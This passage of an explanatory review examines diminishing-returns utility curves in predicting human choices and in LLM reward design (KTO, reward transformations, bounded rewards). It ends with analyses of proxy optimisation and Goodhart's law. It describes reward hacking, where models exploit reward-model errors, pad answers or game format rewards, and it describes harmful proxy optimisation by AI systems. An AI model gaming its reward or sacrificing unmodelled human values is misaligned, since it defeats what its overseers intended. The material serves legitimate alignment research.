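The published version, *Predicting human decisions with behavioural theories and machine learning* (2025), extends the claim to large datasets and to cases where "the theory alone falters". Its combined model, BEAST-GB, predicted choices in large datasets better than deep neural networks did, and Plonsky and colleagues also report good predictions across different experimental settings. Theory may have kept helping here, even though the benefit of pretraining vanished, because BEAST-GB uses theory as an input, which remains available for every prediction however long training continues. BEAST's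 simulated outcomes may also contain patterns that a general-purpose model would need a lot of data to find.

Theory was less useful when gambles were described without numbers, since a formula for the utility of money is of limited use when the amounts aren't stated. *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries* (2025) examines choices between verbal descriptions, such as an option that is appealingly consistent but offers no surprisingly high rewards. The researchers tried several ways of adding BEAST, including using language models to extract the features it needs from the text. Models without behavioural theory predicted choices better.

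### Large models trained on human choices

Centaur (2025) takes the data-driven approach much further. It is a large language model that was further trained on Psych-101, a collection of more than ten million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. Centaur also predicted behaviour in several kinds of experiment that its training had not covered. Smaller models and models without the additional training did so less consistently.

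Critics such as the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers doubt that accurate predictions make Centaur a model of the human mind. In one of their tests, Centaur could recall 256 digits, far more than people can. Centaur's input includes a participant's earlier answers, so some of its accuracy may come from detecting habits, such as repeating the previous choice, rather than from learning how people value gambles.

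Centaur is also not a clean example of learning from data alone, because the original language model had already learned from an enormous amount of text, which very probably included textbook explanations of risk aversion and diminishing returns. Its success shows that a designer can predict choices well without writing down a utility function, but not whether the model relies on something like diminishing returns internally, or whether a constraint would improve it.

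### New people and new gambles

A model trained on one group of people often has to predict the answers of another. Andrews and colleagues tested this with 44 groups of participants from 14 papers. For each gamble, which had at most two outcomes, participants had stated their certainty equivalent, the guaranteed amount they considered equally good. The researchers compared expected-utility theory and cumulative prospect theory with two flexible methods, a random forest and kernel regression, which predicts mainly from the answers to similar gambles.

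When training and test data came from the same group, each flexible method was more accurate than both theories in 38 of the 44 groups. The difference was small. On average, the error was 1.06 times the random forest's for cumulative prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected-utility theory.

The researchers then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for every possible pair. They divided each error by the lowest error any model achieved when fitted directly to the test group, because some groups are harder to predict than others. A value of 1 means training on a different group did no harm, and a value of 2 means the error was twice that lowest error.

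To describe what might happen with a new group, they calculated forecast intervals. There are 44 × 43, or 1,892, pairs of training and test groups. For each model, they sorted the 1,892 errors and took the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile. This range contains 90% of the observed errors, but a new group was not part of the calculation, so the guarantee is weaker. With 44 groups, the probability that the next error falls in the range is at least

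$$2\times0.95\times\frac{43}{45}-1\approx0.81$$

The guarantee assumes that the new group comes from the same source as the existing ones. This assumption is questionable here because 30 of the groups took part in a single international study. However, the conclusions were similar when the researchers treated each paper as one group.

The interval ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for cumulative prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest. In good cases the two were about equally accurate, and the random forest was better in about 35% of pairs. In bad cases its error could be much larger, up to about 32 times that of prospect theory. Someone who cares about average performance on familiar data might choose the random forest, while someone who needs to avoid occasional large errors on new data has good reason to choose prospect theory.

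Theory had an advantage over the flexible methods when the gambles changed, not when only the people did. In the international study, participants in 29 countries answered the same 27 questions, and those in the remaining country answered 23 of them. When Andrews and colleagues repeated the analysis with only these groups, the forecast intervals for the error in dollars were indistinguishable. Changes in people's attitudes affect every model that learned from a different population.

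Andrews and colleagues illustrate this with a group that values an even chance of 10 dollars or nothing at 3 dollars. A utility function $x^b$ with $b$ of about 0.58 and a decision tree that predicts 3 dollars for every gamble both fit that answer. If another group values the same gamble at 4 dollars, both models are wrong by a dollar. Suppose a third group values a gamble with a 10% chance of 20 dollars and a 90% chance of 10 dollars at 11 dollars. The utility function predicts just under 11 dollars, but the decision tree still predicts 3, even though the gamble cannot pay less than 10.

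The useful assumption in this example is that people combine payoffs with their probabilities, not that utility is curved. Combining them keeps the predicted value between the smallest and largest payoffs. A straight-line utility function would predict exactly 11 dollars for the new gamble, its average payoff, though its prediction for the original gamble would be 2 dollars too high.

The full data fit this explanation. In three of the groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When the random forest learned from one of these groups, its error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times for the other training groups. Its forecast interval also shrank considerably when it learned from three groups at once. Broader data can therefore replace some of the theory if they cover the kinds of gamble the model has to predict.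 In the puzzle-sales data, by contrast, the unconstrained network still made the best forecasts when tested on a later period.

### Separating curvature from probability weighting

Andrews and colleagues also tested simplified versions of prospect theory, which makes it possible to estimate how much diminishing returns contributed. Some versions had a curved utility function but no probability weighting, and others had probability weighting but a straight-line utility function. The table gives each model's average error within groups, relative to the random forest, and the upper end of its forecast interval across groups.

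| Model | Adjustable numbers | Error within groups | Upper end across groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curvature only, same for gains and losses | 1 | 1.21 | 2.14 |
| Curvature only, separate for gains and losses | 2 | 1.22 | 2.35 |
| Weighting only, simple | 1 | 1.12 | 2.54 |
| Weighting only, flexible | 2 | 1.08 | 2.47 |
| Separate curvature and simple weighting | 3 | 1.07 | 2.60 |
| Separate curvature and flexible weighting | 4 | 1.06 | 2.62 |
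| Random forest | – | 1.00 | 6.42 |

Within groups, probability weighting reduced the error much more than curvature did. Adding weighting to the model with separate curvature lowered the relative error from 1.22 to 1.07 or 1.06. Adding curvature to a model that already had weighting lowered it only from 1.12 to 1.07, or from 1.08 to 1.06. Assuming diminishing returns reduced the error by about 2% to 4% once the model included weighting.

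The evidence that diminishing returns transfer especially well across groups is mixed. The curvature-only models had the lowest upper ends, but adding curvature to the weighting models slightly raised theirs, from 2.54 to 2.60 and from 2.47 to 2.62. The curvature-only models also lost their advantage when errors were measured in dollars. Their upper ends were then 16.41 and 16.13, compared with 15.83 and 17.19 for the models with straight-line utility. All four are about half the random forest's 31.39. Theory greatly reduced the risk of large errors on new gambles, but models without diminishing returns provided nearly the whole benefit.

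These figures measure how much curvature improves prediction, and they may understate how curved people's utility is. Pessimistic weighting can produce the same caution as a curved utility function, so the weighting may already account for some real diminishing returns. The comparison also lacks a model that uses only average payoffs, which would show how much curvature improves prediction without weighting.

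Andrews and colleagues restricted the curved models to diminishing or constant returns to the size of a gain or loss. Removing that restriction while keeping everything else the same would have isolated its effect, but neither this study nor the larger experiments with neural networks report such a test.

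## Training language models with curved rewards

Several methods for training language models use curves that flatten, and their designers sometimes justify the shape by citing diminishing returns or prospect theory. But most of these curves control how strongly training changes the model rather than describe how much people value more of some quality in an answer. Good results with them are therefore only weak evidence about the shape of human preferences.

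### Three places for a curve

In the standard method, as Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, describe it, developers fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers and then train the language model to maximise

$$\text{average score}-\beta\times\text{KL divergence from the starting model}$$

The KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that distance. The ideal solution multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\text{score}/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1. With $\beta=1$, a one-point lead in score over another answer multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by about 2.7.

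| Where the curve is | Its input | What flattening means |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | A feature of the answer, such as the number of correct facts | Each extra fact adds less to the score |
| Training loss | How much more likely training has made an answer | Training stops pushing on answers that have already moved far |
| Transformation of the score | The reward model's score | Each extra point of score counts for less |

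Only a curve in the reward model limits how utility can depend on something measurable, as the floor-area constraint does. Most research is about curves in the loss and the transformation.

### A loss modelled on prospect theory

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without a separate reward model. It scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it,

$$r=\log\frac{\pi(\text{answer})}{\pi_0(\text{answer})}$$

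where $\pi$ is the answer's probability under the model in training and $\pi_0$ its probability under the starting model. DPO then adjusts the model until these scores, multiplied by $\beta$, fit people's comparisons under the Bradley–Terry formula.

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, replaced comparisons with separate labels, so that a person only has to mark each answer as good or bad. Their method, Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), gives each labelled answer the value

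$$v=\begin{cases}\lambda_D\,\sigma\big(\beta(r-z_0)\big) & \text{if the answer is good}\\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta(z_0-r)\big) & \text{if it is bad}\end{cases}\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

and trains the model to raise the average value. The reference point $z_0$ is the average score of the model's own answers, which KTO estimates roughly by pairing answers with the wrong prompts. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much good and bad examples count.

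Ethayarajh and colleagues found prospect theory's value function numerically unstable in training, so they used the sigmoid $\sigma$, which is also concave for gains and convex for losses. With $\beta=0.1$ and weights of 1, a good answer has a value of 0.50 at the reference point, 0.73 when its score is 10 above and 0.88 when it is 20 above. The first 10 points add 0.23 and the next 10 add 0.15. The value is 0.27 when the score is 10 below the reference point and 0.12 when it is 20 below.

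These points measure the change in an answer's probability on a logarithmic scale, not money or quality. A score of 10 means that the model has become about 22,000 times as likely to give that exact answer. Small changes in the probability of each word can produce a ratio this large because they multiply together. The curve's shape also depends on the scale. If one plots the value of a good answer against the probability ratio instead of its logarithm, the curve is concave throughout for any $\beta$ below 1. Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that a curve for monetary gambles almost certainly differs from how people judge text.

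Still, the method worked well. With GPT-4 as the judge, KTO without a preliminary round of supervised training beat DPO on Llama models of 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, though the difference was statistically significant only for the smallest and largest. On Pythia models, the two methods did not differ significantly. KTO also needs less data. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, which removed 72% of the data, a KTO-trained model won 63% of its comparisons with reference answers, against 60% for DPO on the full data. The margins of error are nearly four points, so the two results are effectively tied.

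### Is it the human-like curve?

Ethayarajh and colleagues also changed the shape of the curve while keeping the rest of KTO the same. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 39.0 | 46.3 |
| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 |
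| KTO, S-shaped curve | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| KTO without a reference point | 49.5 | 49.0 |
| KTO, concave everywhere | 42.5 | 43.2 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 |
| KTO, S-shaped, $\beta$ ten times smaller | 54.0 | 49.8 |

The shape of the curve matters, but diminishing returns throughout did not help. Replacing KTO's S-shaped curve with $\log\sigma$, which is concave everywhere and is also used by DPO, removed nearly all of KTO's advantage over DPO.

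The S-shaped curve may have performed better because it limits the effect of bad labels, whether or not it resembles human psychology. Suppose someone marks a poor answer as good, and the model gives it such a low probability that $\beta(r-z_0)=-3$. The slope of the curve determines how strongly the example affects training. Compared with its effect at the reference point, the example has 18% of the effect on the S-shaped curve but 1.9 times the effect on the concave curve, where the examples most likely to be mislabeled therefore affect training most. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that KTO does well partly because it ignores noisy data, at the risk of also ignoring difficult examples that are labeled correctly. A statistician might choose a bounded loss for the same reason, without relying on prospect theory.

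Other details also count against the psychological explanation. Making $\beta$ ten times smaller makes the curve bend ten times more gradually, yet the results were about as good. However, a smaller $\beta$ also lets the model drift further, so it can still reach the bend. In prospect theory, losses count about 2.25 times as much as gains, but KTO weights good and bad examples equally by default, and Ethayarajh and colleagues generally recommend giving the good ones up to 1.5 times the total weight of the bad ones.

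Later comparisons suggest that KTO's advantage depends on the data. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with both methods on the same pool of computer programs, labelled by whether they passed their tests. Across seven scores, the two methods differed by at most 0.012 on a 0-to-1 scale, with KTO ahead on five. Program tests are less noisy than human opinions, so the small difference is consistent with the idea that KTO's advantage comes from ignoring bad labels.

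In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) applied five methods for making answers more accurate, including one based on KTO, to the same starting model. None of the resulting models significantly outperformed the starting model on a common benchmark. The released KTO-based model did improve on its own starting point, but the retrained version, trained without general-purpose data, did not. The KTO loss alone therefore cannot explain the published gain.

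*Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) added probability weighting, the other half of prospect theory, on the assumption that people distort the probabilities of text as they distort the probabilities of winning or losing money. Its method regularly replaces the fixed starting model with a recent copy of the model in training, and puts uneven limits on how far each word's probability can move. Models that learn from their own fresh answers usually do better than models that learn from a fixed dataset, and in these experiments their win rates were 1.3 to 1.6 times as high. The two changes closed that gap for DPO, KTO and a third method, GRPO. These methods have differently shaped value curves, so the exact shape does not seem decisive. Both changes could also help for reasons unrelated to psychology, and Chicago Booth's *AI Works Better When It's a Little Bit Human* notes that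 prospect theory is only one possible explanation.

### Flattening high scores

Suppose two answers are identical except that one contains a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone would choose the corrected answer, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives it a much higher score, even though the correction is worth little. A large difference in score can therefore reflect widespread agreement rather than a strong preference.

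Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, address this mismatch by transforming the score $r$ before training:

$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$$

Here $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of an answer that counts as good enough, and $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$ is the probability of preferring the new answer to that one. The curve is concave everywhere. It rises almost one for one with $r$ far below the reference score and levels off towards zero above it.

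Wang and colleagues derive this shape from the goal of making the model answer as the starting model would if it gave only good answers, meaning those better than the reference. By Bayes' rule, this requires multiplying each answer's starting probability by the probability that the answer is good. Training with $\beta=1$ multiplies the starting probability by $e^u$, so $u$ must be the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. The derivation doesn't use measurements of how people value quality.

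An answer that beats the reference 99% of the time has a raw score 4.6 above the reference, and one that beats it 99.9% of the time has a raw score 6.9 above it. Training on raw scores multiplies the likelihood of the better answer relative to the other by about 10. Their transformed scores are −0.010 and −0.001, so training on those multiplies it by only 1.01. The transformation changes little for answers that rarely beat the reference. When one answer beats it 10% of the time and another 1% of the time, training multiplies the relative likelihood of the better one by 11 with raw scores and by 10 with transformed scores. Training on transformed scores therefore concentrates on prompts that the model still answers badly.

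Wang and colleagues give two reasons for treating the 99% and 99.9% answers almost alike. People would notice little difference between them, and a learned reward model probably can't tell them apart reliably. Only the first reason concerns diminishing returns in human preferences, but either could explain better results after training.

The transformation also changes how training balances helpfulness against harmlessness. Suppose answer A has a 90% chance of being helpful enough and a 90% chance of being harmless enough, while answer B's chances are 45% and 99%. The raw scores add up to about 4.4 for both answers, so B's extreme harmlessness makes up for its mediocre helpfulness. Adding the transformed scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for A and 0.45 for B, so training favours A by a factor of 1.8. If the two judgements are independent for a given answer,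 this product is the chance that the answer is both helpful and harmless enough.

In experiments with a small version of Google's PaLM 2, the transformed scores gave higher win rates than the raw ones at every distance from the starting model. Models trained on the transformed scores also relied less on features that the reward model overrated, such as list formatting and advice to consult a professional. When Wang and colleagues combined helpfulness and harmlessness, the transformation helped even when they picked the best of several answers without further training. They attribute this mainly to a better balance between the two goals, since the model had not moved far enough to exploit many of the reward model's errors.

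Concavity helped only when the curve bent at a sensible level of quality for each prompt. Wang and colleagues usually placed the bend at the 85th percentile of the starting model's own answers. When they used the log-sigmoid with a reference score of zero for every prompt, results were worse than with raw scores. Subtracting a reference score without bending the curve made no difference.

### Bounded rewards

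*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) studies transformations of the reward as a defence against reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors. They argue that the reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. They use $\sigma(r-r_{\text{ref}})$, without the logarithm, so the reward stays between 0 and 1. This curve is S-shaped, but training starts from answers about as good as the reference, so improvements fall on the half that flattens.

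They trained a 2-billion-parameter model with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm, and had another model compare its answers with the starting model's. The win rates below adjust for length.

| Reward used in training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% |
| Raw score | 0.1% |
| Raw score, clipped around its running average | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Straight-line rescaling to between 0 and 1 | 67.0% |
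| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

The straight-line rescaling achieved about four-fifths of the sigmoid's improvement over the starting model without any curvature, so keeping the reward within fixed limits seems to matter much more than diminishing returns. Clipping around the running average failed, perhaps because its limits can rise along with the scores. The log-sigmoid levels off at the top but has no lower limit, so a very bad answer can produce a huge penalty.

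Training on the raw score also had little protection against over-optimisation in this comparison, because the penalty for moving away from the starting model had a coefficient of only 0.005. When Fu and colleagues raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 in a separate test, the reward model's scores fell but the answers improved. Capping the raw score had a similar effect.

One result favours curves that rise early over those that rise late. A curve that rose slowly, then steeply, then levelled off abruptly produced lower win rates early in training and reward hacking later. It differed from the sigmoid in where and how suddenly it bent, as well as in its early acceleration, so this is only a rough test of diminishing against accelerating returns.

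Fu and colleagues attribute the sigmoid's benefit mostly to how PPO trains. PPO uses a second network, the critic, to predict future reward, and very large rewards make its predictions unstable. The sigmoid helped less with GRPO, which has no critic. It also helped little on one of the four base models, which didn't collapse even with raw scores. It did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training, but mainly kept the model good for longer, which gives developers more time to stop. In a small check, two of the researchers preferred the trained model's answers in 70.0% and 71.5% of 200 comparisons, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%.

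Flattening the curve can also slow training, because a saturated curve gives the likely answers nearly equal scores. Razin and colleagues proved that such small differences in reward have this effect. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) describes a similar problem with rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a judge model applies to each answer. If the reward uses the judge's probability that the answer meets each criterion, confident judgements put those probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that the reward distinguishes little more than pass from fail.

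Rubrics also require balancing several criteria, as helpfulness and harmlessness do. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) points out that with an ordinary weighted sum, an answer can miss a critical criterion and make up the lost reward by meeting easier ones. *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a case from mathematics training in which the total reward rose while accuracy fell, because the model had collected nearly all the reward available for format and length.

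Giving less reward for each further gain on a criterion would encourage balance, but some designers go further. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the whole reward to zero if an answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Meeting the last essential criterion then releases all the reward at once, a jump that a diminishing-returns constraint would forbid. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) adjusts the credit for each criterion according to the other criteria it depends on. Its rule is monotone but does not have to be concave.

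### Curves in the features of an answer

Hardly any published work requires a learned reward model to have diminishing returns in a named feature of an answer, such as its length or its number of correct facts. The nearest example is a reward that researchers wrote by hand. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, found that a model rewarded only for the share of its claims that were correct learned to give short answers with few facts. They therefore used

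$$\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,B$$

where $F$ is the number of correct claims, $T$ is the total number of claims, and $B$ is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the starting model's and 0 otherwise. In the logarithmic term, the eleventh correct fact adds $0.087\lambda$ and the fifty-first adds $0.019\lambda$. The trained model made false claims less often, by 23.1 percentage points on average, and gave 23% more correct facts. These figures compare the whole reward with no such training, so they do not isolate the effect of the logarithm.

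The logarithm may not have been active, since Amatya and colleagues report that the released settings have $\lambda=0$. The remaining terms still reward detail with diminishing returns. If all of an answer's claims are correct, the first term gives it 0.50 for one claim, 0.67 for two and 0.91 for ten. When Amatya and colleagues trained a model with this reward, using a tenth of the published amount of training, 36% of its biographies contained claims that were true but irrelevant to the prompt. Chen and colleagues had seen the same problem in early experiments, when a model that knew little about an immigration lawyer filled its answer with facts about immigration law. Diminishing returns don't solve this problem if the reward counts irrelevant claims.

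Other research makes the features of reward models visible without restricting the shape of each feature's effect on the score. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, break a reward model's internal activity into features that people can interpret and compute the score from those. A designer could presumably add shape constraints to such a model. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) fits a curve to the effect of length so that it can remove that effect, which it treats as a bias.

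*reward-lens* (2026) measured how one reward model's score changed as researchers strengthened concepts such as agreement or verbosity in its internal activity. The score rose in a straight line over the range tested, with no sign of diminishing returns. The slope for each of the six concepts was between 2.8 and 3.0 times the concept's alignment with the weights that compute the final score. Adding the concept just before those weights would produce this pattern. The straight lines therefore probably reflect the model's architecture and are poor evidence about preferences.

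The term "monotonicity" can also mislead here. *On Monotonicity in AI Alignment* (2025) uses it to mean that training on a preference makes the preferred answer more likely, which doesn't always happen. It does not use the term to mean that more of a feature raises the score.

One argument for leaving the reward model unconstrained and applying a curve to its scores later draws on *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026), which studies systems that predict a yes-or-no outcome. Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training for accurate prediction and applying the user's values afterwards is at least as good for every later decision as building those values into the training. Building them in can be better when users find it hard to apply their values to the predictions. By analogy, a reward model that only predicts people's choices lets developers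 try different curves without collecting new data or retraining the model.

### Changing how people state their preferences

A designer can also ask people to answer in a way that suits the model, instead of changing the model to suit people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, using short stretches of behaviour in a game. A vehicle loses a point for each move and gains one for each coin and 50 for reaching its goal. Some learning methods assume that people prefer the stretch that collects more points, while others assume that they prefer the one with better decisions, which might mean passing up a coin to get closer to the goal.

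The researchers tried to move people towards one assumption or the other in three ways:

- Showing people the relevant totals brought their answers close to either assumption. This is impractical outside an experiment, because it requires knowing the true rewards in advance.
- Training people to judge by one standard also worked well. In a follow-up, however, people had to apply their training in a new setting, and for one of the assumptions their answers there did not fit it at all, perhaps because the task was too tiring.
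- Rewording the question had smaller effects, which were significant only for some assumptions in some settings.

These experiments did not consider risk aversion, so they did not test diminishing returns. A similar approach could make data fit a diminishing-returns model better, for example by training raters to give each extra fact in an answer less credit than the last. The learned curve would then reflect that training, so it would not be evidence that the raters' own preferences had that shape.

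## What happens when a system optimises the learned preferences

A slightly wrong utility function can predict choices almost perfectly and still lead to a terrible decision, because the option it scores highest may be unlike anything in the data.

### Two goods and a fixed budget

Suppose a system has 100 dollars a week to spend on food and heating for a renter. Her true utility from $x$ dollars of food and $y$ dollars of heating is

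$$5.1\log x+4.9\log y$$

The system has learned from her choices between weekly budgets that all gave 45 to 55 dollars to each good. In that range, the straight-line utility $0.102x+0.098y$ is very close to her true utility function. If her errors follow the Bradley–Terry formula, the choice probabilities under the two functions always differ by less than 1.4 percentage points. For example, the probability that she chooses 55 dollars of food and 45 of heating over 50 of each is 49.2% under the true function and 50.5% under the straight line. Telling the functions apart at two standard errors would take more than 6,000 choices between those two budgets.

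The optimiser now has to divide the 100 dollars.

| Food / heating (dollars) | Straight-line utility | True, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 50 / 50 | 10.000 | 39.120 |
| 51 / 49 | 10.004 | 39.122 |
| 99 / 1 | 10.196 | 23.4 |
| 100 / 0 | 10.200 | Falls without limit |

With linear utility, a dollar of food is always worth 4% more than a dollar of heating, so the system spends the whole budget on food. This budget scores only 0.2 higher than an even split, a difference so small that the model predicts the renter would choose the even split 45% of the time. The optimiser still picks the budget with the highest score, however small the difference. With logarithmic utility, the best budget is 51% food and 49% heating.

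The curve also makes mistakes about the weights less harmful. If the system mixed up the weights on food and heating, the logarithmic version would move two dollars from one to the other, while the straight-line version would move all 100.

A diminishing-returns constraint does not guarantee this protection, because it allows the utility function to be a straight line. The function has to bend, and how much it bends matters when the weights are less equal. With 80% of the weight on food and 20% on heating, the system gives heating 20 dollars under logarithmic utility and about 6 dollars under square-root utility. Under $x^{0.9}$, which also has diminishing returns, it gives heating about a hundredth of a cent.

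Each good also needs its own diminishing-returns curve. Taking the logarithm of the total linear score would still rank the all-food budget first, because a logarithm never changes the order of the scores. This is why transforming helpfulness and harmlessness scores before adding them can improve the balance between the two in language-model training.

Splitting the budget is a mistake if the goods have thresholds, as train fares do.

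### Armstrong's robot

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise it. The all-food budget is an example. In 2019 Stuart Armstrong, who with Mindermann had argued that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences, asked when such one-sided results are a mistake.

His example is a robot on a row of squares that can move one square per turn or stay where it is. One possible reward function gives a point for each turn on the left square, and the other gives a point for each turn on the right square. The robot assigns them probabilities of 50.1% and 49.9% and will never learn which is correct. Its best policy is to go to the left square and stay there. Over 1,000 turns it can expect 501 points on the left square, compared with 499 on the right.

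Someone who cares only about the right square would want the robot to always stay on the more probable square if she did not yet know which one that would be, even though it seems wrong that a difference of 0.2 percentage points should make the right square irrelevant. Under this policy, she has an even chance of getting 1,000 points or none, for an average of 500. If the robot divides its time between the squares, she gets fewer than 500 because it wastes turns crossing the middle. She would object to the one-sided policy only after learning that the left square was more probable. Someone who cares only about the left square would make the same choice in advance.

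Armstrong then gives both reward functions mildly diminishing returns. After $n$ turns on a square, the next turn there is worth

$$\frac{1}{1+\log n}$$

so the thousandth turn is still worth about an eighth of the first. He also adds a small chance that the experiment ends on each turn, so that the robot cannot put off a move indefinitely. The best policy now keeps returning to both squares, whatever their probabilities, as long as neither is zero. The reward on the robot's current square keeps falling towards zero, while the reward waiting on the other one stays the same, so eventually it is worth crossing over.

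"Eventually" can be a very long time. Suppose the robot has spent one turn on each square and can switch between them freely. If it assigns the left square a probability of 90%, it spends about 3,000 turns there before the right square is worth another visit. At 99%, it spends about $10^{42}$ turns. Mild curvature therefore guarantees balance only if the robot has unlimited time.

Armstrong concludes that people fear Goodhart's law partly because they know implicitly that their values are not linear, while the problems they study use linear reward functions. For example, a universe with twice as much friendship and no fun is worse than one with both. Two small changes might cancel out, but he expects that making both a million times larger would usually leave the world much worse. If people's values were linear and his other conditions held, they would have no reason to fear the robot's one-sided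 policy.

### The other conditions

Armstrong thinks the most important condition is that the true reward function is among the candidates and has a fair share of the probability. He expects this condition to fail often, because designers tend to write simple functions that leave out something crucial, and many learning methods also favour simple functions. The true function may therefore get a very low probability or none. If it is missing, adding diminishing returns to the other candidates does not supply it.

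The system must also maximise the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities, instead of choosing only the most probable one. And the true function must not be much harder to satisfy than its rivals. Raising a recorded figure for human flourishing is easier than helping people flourish, so a system that averages the two goals will put most of its effort into raising the figure. Armstrong proposes rescaling all the functions to a common range, though he notes that every standard way of doing this causes some distortion.

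The last condition concerns how the goals interact. Suppose another square gives 0.7 points a turn under the left-hand reward function and 0.5 under the right-hand one. Its average is about 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left square, so the robot stays on this compromise square and scores fairly well under both functions. But if the extra square instead gives 1.5 points under one function and takes away 0.1 under the other, its average is about 0.70. The robot then stays there even though this does harm if the second function is the true one.

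### Objections to the argument

One commenter pointed out that the exact rate at which returns diminish may be hard to learn, and that a wrong rate can cause milder versions of the same problems. The food and heating example supports this, because budgets close to an even split hardly distinguish a logarithm from a straight line, so they can't distinguish a logarithm from a square root either. Yet with unequal weights, the logarithm and the square root lead to quite different spending.

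The same commenter doubted that averaging over several possible rates would help, because the candidates whose returns diminish most slowly would dominate the average. Suppose a system gives a 99% probability to logarithmic utility, under which the next unit of a good is worth $1/x$, and 1% to linear utility, under which every unit is worth 0.01. At 100 units, logarithmic utility accounts for 99% of the average value of another unit. At 10,000 units the two contribute about equally, and at a million linear utility accounts for 99%. A system with enough resources would therefore act almost as if returns never diminished, even though it considers that very unlikely.

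Another objection was that Armstrong's robot cannot learn anything more about the true reward function. A system that can learn should almost always do so before committing to the most probable function or to an average. If the robot could use one turn to ask which square was correct, its expected score over 1,000 turns would rise from about 500 to nearly 1,000. Armstrong agreed that it would be a mistake to treat a learning problem as if no learning were possible. A system that can learn may gain far more from asking a good question than from assuming a particular curve.

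Commenters also questioned Armstrong's account of how goals interact. One worried that limited resources would usually set goals against each other. Armstrong replied that limited resources can still leave room for mutual gains, as they do in most of the economy, and that the real problem is directly opposed preferences. The commenter also noticed that the points in the harmful example add up to more than those in the compromise (1.4 against 1.2), so calling the harmful case "negative-sum" was misleading. Armstrong accepted the correction and added that diminishing returns reduce the damage when progress on one goal makes the other harder to achieve, but cannot solve the problem when progress on one directly reverses progress on the other.

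### When the model leaves out something people value

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study the case that Armstrong worries about most. In their model, a person's utility increases with each of several attributes of the world. A robot receives a proxy utility function that covers only some of these attributes, and it keeps changing the world to increase the proxy's value. Resources are limited, and no attribute can fall below its own minimum level.

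If the robot settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes.

This is not always harmful, since the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true utility can be forced below any level, however low, under two conditions:

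- For every level of utility, the affordable states that reach at least that level form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, going far enough in any direction becomes either unaffordable or worse than that level.
- At least one missing attribute has a low enough minimum, so that the damage becomes severe before the attribute can fall no further.

Diminishing returns help to satisfy the first condition, which holds if three assumptions are true. Utility and resource use must both be sums of separate terms, one per attribute. Each extra unit of an attribute must use at least some fixed amount of resources. As an attribute grows, the utility gained per unit of resources must never increase, and it must approach zero. The robot then gets less and less true value from the attributes it pursues while it takes more and more from the others.

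A curved proxy offers no protection, because the theorem covers every continuous proxy that always increases with its attributes. In one of the paper's examples, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of these four values, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Suppose the values start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the proxy covers only revenue and engagement. True utility may first rise from 18 to 20 as all four values approach 5. But the proxy is highest when revenue and engagement are each about 7.1. If the minimum is zero, the other two values end at zero and true utility falls to 14.1. Using the sum of the logarithms of revenue and engagement as the proxy gives the same result, because the logarithms affect only the balance between the two attributes in the proxy.

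In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth objects that the theorem does not show that optimising a real proxy will do harm, because the minimum levels may prevent it. In his example, true utility is $x+y$, the proxy is $x$, neither value can fall below zero, and the resource limit is $2^x+2^y\le 20$. Optimising the proxy always ends with $x$ at about 4.25 and $y$ at zero, so true utility falls if both values start at 3 but rises slightly if both start at 2. Neth also points out that the closed-and-bounded condition excludes any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can clearly fail for such functions too.

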